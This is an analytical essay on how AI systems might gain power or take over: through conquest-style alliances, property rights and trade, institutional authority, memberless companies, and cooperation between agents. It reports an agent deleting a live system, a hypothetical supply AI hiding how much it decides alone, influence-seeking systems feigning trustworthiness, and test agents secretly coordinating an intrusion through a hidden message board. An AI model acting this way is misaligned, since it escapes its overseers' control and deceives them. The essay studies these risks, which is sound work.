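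Unlike the firms in the model, real firms differ in size, and nobody would know in advance that six was the dangerous number. The loss might also fall on customers or the public instead of the firms, which would make refusal even less likely. But real firms can talk to one another. If five of the ten left together, each of those five would go from −3 to 0, provided the harm was still reversible. However, each firm would prefer to be one of the five that stayed, and competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree to boycott a supplier.

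### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In the Spanish conquests of the Americas, small outside forces used local conflicts to gain power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue that an AI might take over without overwhelming technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the siege of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the army.

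Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited himself to meet the emperor, Atahualpa, and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks that better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home. He suggests that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. They knew how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. In his version for AI, people with AI advisers would defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers would be in charge.

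Historians broadly support Kokotajlo's account of Cortés's allies. Ross Hassig and Matthew Restall both give native forces much of the credit for the fall of Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had been fighting the Aztecs for generations and wanted them beaten. For a time they may have used the Spaniards as much as the Spaniards used them. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. This is partly true, but Tlaxcala kept its own local government and some privileges under Spanish rule.

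The Tlaxcalans were in a similar position to the firms in the game. Each group that joined Cortés could hope to weaken an old enemy, and together they made a foreign power the strongest in the region. But they couldn't have known that a larger Spanish empire would follow.

Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 with a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, and it killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac before the siege of Tenochtitlan. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro encountered, though historians disagree about whether it was smallpox. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had made his first alliances before smallpox arrived, that it also struck his allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. He added that even if disease had cut native strength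 by 90 percent, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered.

The 90 percent figure usually refers to the fall in population over about a century, so it overstates the losses before these campaigns. But the deaths of rulers and commanders can weaken a society far out of proportion to the number of people it loses. Kokotajlo conceded that he might have to narrow his conclusion to the claim that a modest advantage is enough when combined with chaos. The narrower claim seems right for Peru, at least.

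His reply to the charge of picking convenient cases is less convincing. He points out that all three men came from the same corner of Europe in the same few decades, and that he predicted a third case before he had heard of Afonso. But the conquistadors had several failures, though he writes that they had few. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Spain didn't conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. Even Afonso, who in Kokotajlo's account had completed his plan by 1513, failed to take Aden that year and didn't secure Hormuz until 1515.

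The support the conquerors received from home also weakens the analogy. Afonso was the governor of Portuguese India and commanded royal fleets. Cortés was a rebel for a while, but he took over the troops sent to arrest him, and ships arriving on the coast brought him more men, horses and gunpowder. Kokotajlo describes the conquests as more or less the work of private groups, but notes that Afonso had more reinforcements and acknowledges that claiming to represent a great kingdom may have got Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. An AI hunted by its own developer would have no comparable support unless it found a human sponsor.

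Another reader asked why such takeovers are so rare today, and suggested that powerful countries would punish them. News also travels faster now. Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage 13 years before Pizarro did much the same to Atahualpa, but as far as historians know, nobody had warned Atahualpa. Atahualpa filled a room with gold as a ransom, and Pizarro had him killed anyway. An AI that broke its word so openly would find it much harder to convince its next partner. The conquests are good evidence that an outsider can multiply its strength by joining local conflicts, but much weaker evidence that a small advantage is enough, because in each case the outsider also had a disaster to exploit or the support of a state.

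### Trade as a way to keep the peace

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that letting AI systems own property and make contracts would make a violent conflict with humanity less likely. They are concerned with misaligned systems of roughly human ability, which might win such a conflict but could also lose. They recommend the opposite of banning deals with AI systems, which is one response to the risk that such deals could make an AI powerful.

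Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at any time. The owner has good reason to do so if the system pursues goals of its own. A misaligned AI that understands this has reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with invented payoffs, in which "attack" means a serious attempt to disable the other side permanently. For humans, that includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

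| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans don't attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty wouldn't solve it, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

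Courts can enforce small contracts, as long as the law lets the AI sue. If an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time and the buyer doesn't provide it, a court can order the buyer to do so. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. But unlike an attack, trades can be repeated, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained 5,001.

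This doesn't remove the possibility of war. Each side should still attack if it expects the other to, so mutual attack and long-term trade are both stable outcomes. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help the two sides settle on trade by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate. They would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have, but not broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves. They also argue that a right not to be shut down would do little good on its own, because people would gain nothing from it and could withdraw it whenever they liked.

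The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting and write that including it would only require more rounds. But if each side values the next trade at a fraction d of the present one, because it is impatient or because the trading might stop, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d). This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI would have to value a trade a year from now at more than about 80 percent of a trade today. If it valued the future less than that, no number of rounds would be enough.

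The model also treats humanity as a single player. In the ten-firm game, every contract benefits both the AI and the firm that signs it, but the firms still end up worse off. Salib and Goldstein show why humanity might gain from trading with AI systems, but individual companies would make the contracts, with little reason to count the harm to everyone else.

Some evidence supports the idea that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) notes research suggesting that while trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, trade with many others can make it more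 likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. An AI with customers around the world could similarly lose a few of them without much harm to itself.

### Rich AI systems under human law

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for many years that people should care more about whether AI systems obey the law than about whether they share human values. *Prefer Law to Values* compares a future full of very capable machines to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree has little to sell, so low prices and respect for property matter much more than whether the locals value the retiree's skills. If AI systems keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their savings.

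*What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023) predicts that the most likely future "looks like lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs under pressure from competition and the law. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings now could support many descendants, even among much richer neighbours, if property rights are secure later.

Some invented numbers illustrate how Hanson's future might look. Suppose people own 90 percent of the world's wealth and AI systems own 10 percent. Human wealth grows by 10 percent a year and AI wealth by 30 percent. After 30 years, people are more than 17 times as rich, but their share of the world's wealth has fallen below 6 percent without anyone stealing from them. Whether they can keep that share depends on whether the AI systems that own the rest have a reason to respect it.

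Guive Assadi, another supporter of AI property rights, has an answer that doesn't depend on AI systems needing human workers. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that an AI with its own property would hesitate to take people's property, because its own might be taken next. In *48* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he contrasts this with Salib and Goldstein's proposal. He says people could live entirely on income from what they own, and AI systems would leave them alone because seizing their assets might damage the capital markets that the AIs also rely on.

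This seems plausible where seizures would be arbitrary, but the line between humans and AI systems is easy to see. American governments took land from Native Americans throughout the nineteenth century, while settlers kept buying and selling land, confident that their own titles were good. AI systems with enough political influence might not even need to break the law, since they could raise taxes on land until people could no longer afford to keep it. A reader commenting on *Give AIs a stake in the future* similarly objected that people might own a great deal and still be persuaded to hand over control. Another reader, replying to Hanson, argued that good laws must also prevent anyone from concentrating power, since whoever has enough of it can ignore the other laws.

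### When the bargain stops paying

Salib and Goldstein agree that their bargain fails once people have nothing to offer, but they think comparative advantage could delay that for a long time. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. She pays an accountant $300 instead, even though the accountant is slower. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers, to free its scarce chips for something more valuable.

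This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI that is short of chips can hire people, who don't need advanced chips to live. An AI that is short of energy has much less reason to hire them, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might take over the world's power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. If an AI could earn more from the land that feeds a worker than from the worker's labour, it would do better to use the land itself than to hire the worker.

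Joseph Carlsmith's later work on the incentives for takeover helps to show when an AI would give up on trade. He asks how much the AI would value a successful takeover, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, how much the AI objects to the steps required, and how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful alternative. If we set aside its objections to the steps, a takeover attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if pS + (1 − p)F is greater than B, where p is the chance of success and S, F and B are the values the AI places on success, failure and its best peaceful alternative.

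Suppose S is 100, F is 0 and B is 40. The AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. If people offer it good terms of trade, so that B rises to 80, that threshold rises to 80 percent. This is the simplest argument for trade, and it doesn't require the AI to care about people.

But trade can also raise the chance that an attack succeeds. If the AI starts with a 30 percent chance, it keeps the peace even when B is only 40. If ten years of trade then raise B to 80 but also give the AI enough money, computing power and allies to raise its chance to 90 percent, it should attack. Although the AI is much more content with peace than before, its chance of success has grown faster than B.

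Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, an AI of moderate power would attack anyway, so the worst rights can do is delay the conflict and make it more destructive. That follows from the payoffs they chose, but in the example based on Carlsmith's factors, an AI with a 30 percent chance of success stays peaceful with no new rights because it would probably lose. If such systems are common, giving them property could turn a manageable risk into a serious one. The most important disagreement between the two views is probably how often a misaligned AI would be in that position, and nobody has good evidence about it.

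Carlsmith also points out that older arguments about AI takeover usually assume a system that could win easily and in many different ways. Such a system would have little reason to consider failure, and it could probably find a route that avoided whatever it was reluctant to do. A weaker system's decision would depend much more on its chance of failure and the routes open to it. For example, it might want to rule a rich and peaceful world but only be able to take over through a war that would leave the world in ruins.

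People have to make a similar calculation about the AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models people choosing whether to trust an AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trust it, people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down. People might therefore attack an AI trading partner that has grown strong enough to win a fight, even if it never planned one.

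Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to keep the balance from shifting toward an AI takeover. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or political influence. Courts could set penalties according to how much a violation would help an AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. People could also keep the ability to destroy the world's advanced chip production, which would make a takeover less attractive. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help by lowering the AI's chance of success.

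Writers who favour AI rights disagree about how secure those rights should be. *Against Coercion* (2026) would let an AI own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers it needs, and nobody could take these away. The paper argues that an AI would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because the arrangement would protect AI systems from one another. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. It argues that shutdown could remain possible under due process, much as courts already settle conflicts between human rights. This seems safer than absolute ownership, but due process takes time, so operators would probably need the power to pause an AI before its case is decided, as police can arrest a suspect before trial.

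### Does AI gaining power mean people losing it?

Bales distinguishes two easily confused meanings of power, power to do things and power over other people. The total amount of power to do things can grow. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients. But when one side has illegitimate power over another, the other side is worse off. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns only power to do things, so showing that people would lose out takes a further argument.

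Bales describes three losses that people might suffer. AI systems could dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them. They could take away people's ability to live good lives, for example by using up the resources they need. Or people could lose their influence over the direction of civilisation, which is closest to what disempowerment means here. People could suffer one of these losses without the others. In the example where people end up 17 times richer with 6 percent of the world's wealth, they might live very well but have almost no say in civilisation's direction. Bales imagines a larger version, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

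How bad things get depends partly on the AI's goals. A system whose goal is to give good advice about one share purchase has little use for the resources of the whole economy, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit or deadline, could always use more resources. Bales regards it as an open question how many future systems will have unlimited goals like this.

He also describes a "Goldilocks zone", in which an AI is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it has nothing to gain from their work or fear from their resistance. Salib and Goldstein hope for trade in much the same range of ability, because there it would benefit both sides. So the conditions that give an AI a reason to trade with people also give it a reason to dominate them. Its choice depends on whether force or trade would get it what it wants with fewer resources. Bales thinks trade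 often could, since war uses up a lot of resources and people would have their own AI systems to help them fight back.

Peaceful trade can still give one side power over the other. Bales mentions critics who say this about international lenders and China's Belt and Road Initiative, which finances roads, ports and railways abroad. How much power it gives depends largely on whether the weaker side can leave. Suppose a town starts buying electricity from a power station owned by an AI system, at half the old price. If the town keeps its old power station in working order, it gets cheaper electricity and the AI has little leverage over it. But if it sells the old station for scrap to save on maintenance, the AI can later charge almost anything, or ask for something other than money.

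## Gaining authority inside companies, law and government

The manager of a power station can shut it down without owning any of it. The engineers do as the manager says because the company pays them to. A position like this increases a person's power because it comes with control over an organization's staff, money and equipment. A city official on an ordinary salary might sign contracts worth $40 million a year, and each one binds the city even if nobody else has read it.

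Computer accounts can carry the same kind of authority. Someone with an administrator's account on a company's network can reset passwords, open files and lock employees out. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had a routine bug to fix. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed a person for giving the agent too much access. That may well be right, and it means the agent could delete the system without hacking anything.

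An AI system with a position of authority in an institution avoids most of the trouble of hiring strangers, because the institution has already recruited staff, leased a building and met its bank's requirements. But the institution must first grant the position, and can revoke it as long as it can operate without the AI.

### From advice to decisions

Institutions usually hand over decisions in steps, and the first step is to ask for advice. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used ChatGPT and similar tools for a second opinion. He could ignore the answers, and he still had a full civil service to consult, so giving up the tools would have been easy.

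The next step is to let the AI write a draft for a person to approve. In 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a bill about stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. That bill was short enough for anyone to check, but on harder decisions, whoever prepares the draft can determine most of the outcome. If an AI cuts 100 bids for a contract to a shortlist of three, an official can still choose freely among those three, but only after the AI has rejected the other 97.

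People also tend to become less careful about what they approve. An official with 200 drafts to approve in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If one draft in 100 is wrong, only two of that day's drafts are bad, and after a few months close reading starts to look like a waste of time. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and digital investigation, found that human oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and end up giving it authority they never meant to give.

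The last step is to let the AI decide alone, as Michigan's unemployment agency did in October 2013 with a system called MiDAS. The system could accuse people of fraud and penalise them without any employee reviewing the case. The agency also cut hundreds of jobs. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself and found that 93 percent were wrong. By then, the state had taken wages and tax refunds from many of the people it had accused.

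MiDAS was fairly simple software with no aims of its own, and it gained nothing from its mistakes. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause this loss.

Michigan put people back in charge of fraud findings in 2015, so even the last step can be reversed. That becomes harder once the people who knew how to do the work have left. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this "capability debt". An organisation keeps up its output while losing the skills, reviewers and apprenticeships that reliable work depends on, and nobody notices the loss until the organisation needs them.

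Suppose an agency has 20 experienced case officers, and each can train one newcomer over two years. If it dismisses all but two and later decides to rebuild, it will have four after two years, eight after four and 16 after six, and it won't get back to 20 until the eighth year. It could hire officers from other agencies, but not if those agencies have dismissed theirs too.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which human judgement looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more to AI, and people then lose the skills they would need to challenge the results. It concludes that the loss becomes irreversible. Michigan's experience suggests this conclusion is too strong for a single agency watched by courts and journalists. The conclusion is more plausible for a whole profession that has stopped training new members.

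### Two insurers

Competition can push organisations to take these steps sooner than they would like. Suppose two rival insurers each settle 100,000 claims a year, with an AI drafting the decisions and staff approving them. If one insurer dismissed its reviewers, it would save $10 a claim, or $1 million a year, but run a 10 percent risk each year of a failure that costs $15 million. That risk costs $1.5 million a year on average, which is more than the insurer would save.

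The insurer's decision to dismiss its reviewers may not look like a mistake for a long time. There is a 59 percent chance that nothing goes wrong in the first five years, and during those years the insurer can charge less and take its rival's customers. The rival's managers may understand the risk, but they have no disaster to show their shareholders as evidence. If they dismiss their own reviewers too, neither company has an advantage any more and both carry the risk.

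An insurance regulator could end this contest by requiring both companies to keep their reviewers. Countries have no regulator above them, so the pressure is hardest to remove in areas where they compete with one another, such as defence. Fashion can add to the pressure. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* observes that people often see replacing workers with AI as a sign of good strategy, so a company may do it before it has any savings to show.

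### A failure that nobody can recover from

In the insurance example, the AI makes mistakes but has no goals of its own. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what could happen if some of the AI systems that institutions depend on sought influence.

His account begins with a milder problem. AI is good at pursuing goals that people can measure over short periods, but many important goals can't be measured that way. A police force can lower the crime figures by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it, and trial and error will favour whichever lowers the figures more. Institutions could keep meeting their targets while the targets became less meaningful.

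Christiano then supposes that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because that is how it gets deployed. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy wouldn't solve the problem, since seeming trustworthy would then be the best way to gain influence. These systems would start by making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail openly, perhaps an automated company that took its customers' money and disappeared, and people would deal with it. Christiano worries that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act.

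Eventually, society would depend on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. At that point, a system that had behaved well only to avoid replacement would no longer have a reason to do so. Christiano expects a widespread breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures push other systems into unfamiliar conditions. It could also happen without obvious destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order that isn't carried out, then discover that their emergency response relies on the same disobedient systems.

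Much depends on whether the systems would fail together. If ten agencies use ten unrelated systems, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in a crisis, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere for the same reason, the chance is 5 percent. Buying from several developers would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar data by similar methods may share some faults.

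Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that this would happen by default. Evidence from deployed systems is still thin. Bollinger and colleagues cite a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared AI transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. These figures can't show how common such behaviour is, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than dull ones and the rise could partly reflect increased use. They do show that small failures of roughly the kind Christiano expected are happening outside laboratories, but not that the systems involved wanted lasting influence.

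In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano added a reason why dependence on AI might deepen unnoticed. At present, someone who applies AI to a task often has to understand the task quite well first. If AI also takes over the work of applying AI to tasks, an institution could automate an activity that none of its staff had ever understood.

### When institutions stop needing people

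*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to gain influence. People steer institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also have to take account of people because they can't run without them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Cultures need people to spread their ideas, so a culture that ruined its followers would tend to die out. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve the people who used to fill them.

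Armies are perhaps the clearest example. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and that worry alone may keep the ruler from giving the order. Machines that always obey would remove that worry. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, made the general point in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. Many of these states give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Governments also look after pensioners without needing much of their labour, largely because pensioners vote. Both cases suggest that strong political rights can survive the loss of economic usefulness, at least while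 officials still carry out what voters choose.

Members of a parliament could go on debating and voting while delegating the drafting of bills, the preparation of the budget and the legal advice on what was possible to AI systems. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. The parliament might lose its influence long before it lost those means. Its ability to recover would depend on whether people could still draft a law or check a budget without the AI systems.

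Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks that unless AI systems are misaligned, a small group of people will probably gain power, rather than everyone losing it. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax it. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control and would have a strong reason to make a deal to prevent it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

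He also doubts that delegation is bad in itself, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions on their behalf. A problem that develops slowly gives people time to study it and respond, with help from AI.

One answer to Davidson is that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends it. The owners of an economy run by AI might be in a similar position, especially if AI systems also ran the courts and police that protected their property. An AI might also be loyal to a ministry or company as an institution, and follow its rules and targets against the wishes of whoever was nominally in charge.

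The royal example has a weakness, though, because English kings could see that they were losing power. They lost it through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, and later kings knew what had happened to their predecessors. Davidson's criticism seems right about the small group at the top, who would have the means and the motive to protect themselves. It is not very comforting for everyone else, because they would lose their influence either way.

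80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates the outcome Davidson expects with an invented scenario. A council of officials and executives directs America's AI development. One company's AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and control what information reaches the other members. The executives get their way on every major decision without seizing anything. The AI in this scenario serves the executives, but a misaligned AI in the same position would have the same influence, and the council would find that influence just as hard to notice.

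Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes things worse, such as competition, but not feedback that might slow or reverse the process, such as resistance. He draws on a history of military technology in which inventions create options and people decide whether to use them. People also act on what they expect. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, fear of losing work to AI could cause serious conflict well before AI can do the work.

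This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to stop it, because the public can favour AI as well as oppose it. Jedlička lists attachment among the forces that will shape events, and thousands of users have already campaigned to keep a chatbot they were fond of.

### Companies with no human members

So far, people have kept the formal authority. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that they may not even need to do that. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed that software could act through a limited liability company, or LLC, that has no members. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, so software that controlled one could in practice do all of these things. His 2019 essay *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* sets out the steps:

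1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement, the document that governs how it is run, which commits it to doing what a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware, and any rights over its software, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company would still have to obey the law, and a state could go to court to dissolve it. If someone sued the company and it didn't respond, it could lose by default. The software would therefore have to be able to hire a lawyer, unless the founder put one on retainer before leaving.

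Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts wouldn't let a company continue after its only member had left. Many states' laws do dissolve an LLC that has gone 90 days without a member. As an alternative, Bayern suggests that the founder create two companies, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each company still has a member but no human members. Bayern adds that the method needs to work in only one state, because other states generally accept the rules of the state where a company was formed.

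LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, thinks Bayern is right about the law and finds the result alarming. An algorithm that controlled a company would gain its rights to privacy, free speech and campaign spending. It could also set up more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. LoPucki expects companies run by algorithms to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison them. He also doubts that governments could regulate them. American states compete to register companies, a company can easily move to a state or country with looser rules, and most states don't know who controls the companies they register.

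LoPucki suggested in 2018 that AI researchers might already have worked out how an AI could earn an income, since programs could beat the best human players at chess and Go. That looks premature, because eight years later all 15 AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' November test lost money.

It is also unclear how much a misaligned AI would gain from a company with no human members, since it could instead pay someone to act as director, as in the server-room example. Bayern similarly notes that organisers could defy the rules and that the authorities would find this very hard to detect. The advantage of Bayern's structure is that the company has no human insiders who could dismiss the AI or report it to the police.

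Legislatures have mostly moved to deny AI legal personhood. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 Parliament decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws may do little about Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed this more directly by proposing to bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. The proposals to give AI systems property rights to keep the peace would require lawmakers to do the opposite.

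Wyoming's 2021 law lets decentralised autonomous organisations register as LLCs. These organisations run partly on software, and people who hold their digital tokens usually vote on what they do. The law is sometimes mistaken for a step towards companies that an AI runs alone, but the Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* points out that legislators designed it for human members.

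Anonymous ownership has proved harder to fix. In 2021, the US Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were LoPucki's main concern.

### AI in public office

The best-known AI officeholder is Albania's Diella, which began in early 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on a government website. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders in stages and free them of corruption. The title was mostly symbolic, because the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human still held the legal authority.

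A system like Diella could gain real power without any change to its legal status if officials routinely accepted its ranking of bids. Whoever set its criteria or maintained its software would then also have power over the contracts, and they could be bribed even though the software can't. By December 2025, Albanian prosecutors were investigating alleged tender rigging at the state agency that had built Diella.

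Brazil's federal audit court has used a system called Alice since 2017. It checks tender documents for signs of trouble and alerts human auditors, who decide what to investigate. Alice has no title and can't cancel a contract. But auditors have limited time, so a tender that Alice doesn't flag may get little attention. For that reason, Alice probably has more effect on public spending than an AI that is a minister in name only.

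In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board and would vote on investments. Hong Kong law doesn't allow software to be a director, so VITAL's vote counted only because the human directors chose to respect it.

There is little evidence of AI systems lobbying governments for aims of their own, but people have used software to imitate public opinion. In 2017, America's telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than seven million submitted by a single college student. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 comments written by an AI model to a federal consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made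 up more than half of the comments received, and in a test people couldn't tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials what he had done.

Both cases show that it is easy to flood a public consultation, but not that doing so changes policy. The telecoms regulator repealed the rule, but its majority had planned to do so from the start. An AI system that summarised the comments for officials would probably have more influence than one that wrote a million of them.

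### A compromised ministry

Bollinger and colleagues use the term "institutional compromise" to describe how an authorised AI system could go wrong. In their invented scenario, a defence ministry under pressure to move quickly buys an AI system to manage military supplies. After limited testing, the ministry gives the system access to stock records, purchasing, transport and budgets.

The system pursues its efficiency targets aggressively, rerouting supplies based on its own assessment of threats and making purchases that differ from what commanders intended. When officials ask why, it gives explanations that satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding alone. Over six months, the ministry adapts its work to the system, so overriding it becomes disruptive. Then war breaks out, and troops in important forward positions turn out to be short of supplies.

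The system in this scenario is pursuing its targets, not power, but it ends up with more authority than anyone meant to give it because it is useful and hard to replace. An influence-seeking system could deliberately use the same position to gain power, for example by recommending that the old software be retired or by steering contracts towards suppliers that only it could coordinate.

Bollinger and colleagues say that the scenario requires only existing capabilities, and they regard the Amazon outage as a small version of it. This seems fair for the early stages, since current agents can exceed their instructions and give plausible reasons for doing so. The later stages also require the ministry to overlook the problem. Armies count their stocks, hold exercises and hear quickly from units that run short, so many people would have to miss six months of misdirected supplies. That would be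 more plausible if the ministry had already replaced those people, or if the shortages affected only items that troops don't use in peacetime.

Outsiders would struggle to detect the problem, because the system has permission for everything it accesses. They might see contracts going to fewer suppliers, spending that no longer matches the ministry's stated strategy, or a series of small amendments that widen what the system may do. Each also has innocent explanations. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to compare the system's decisions with what commanders had wanted, and only the ministry would have records of both. The investigator would also need someone who knew enough about military supply to judge whether the system's explanations made sense.

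## AI systems cooperating with one another

An investigator examining the defence ministry's supply system would probably use another AI system to read six months of orders. If that auditing system concealed what the supply system had done, the ministry might never find out. AI systems that cooperate could also do work that none of them could do alone, just as thousands of people with ordinary abilities can run an airline.

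In the clearest real case so far, AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, reports that the agents were supposed to work independently but used file names in a compromised internal software store as a hidden message board. They shared attack methods there, and some might have failed without that help. They referred to themselves as a "swarm", and one justified carrying on by noting that its peers were doing it. When OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, the agents eventually set it up again.

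Nobody had asked the agents to contact one another. But OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the episode doesn't show how its ordinary products behave.

Anderson expects rogue groups of agents to have more ambitious goals than most single agents, because an agent with a modest goal rarely needs help. The OpenAI agents do seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck, but they still had a modest goal, which was to get the answers to their cybersecurity tests.

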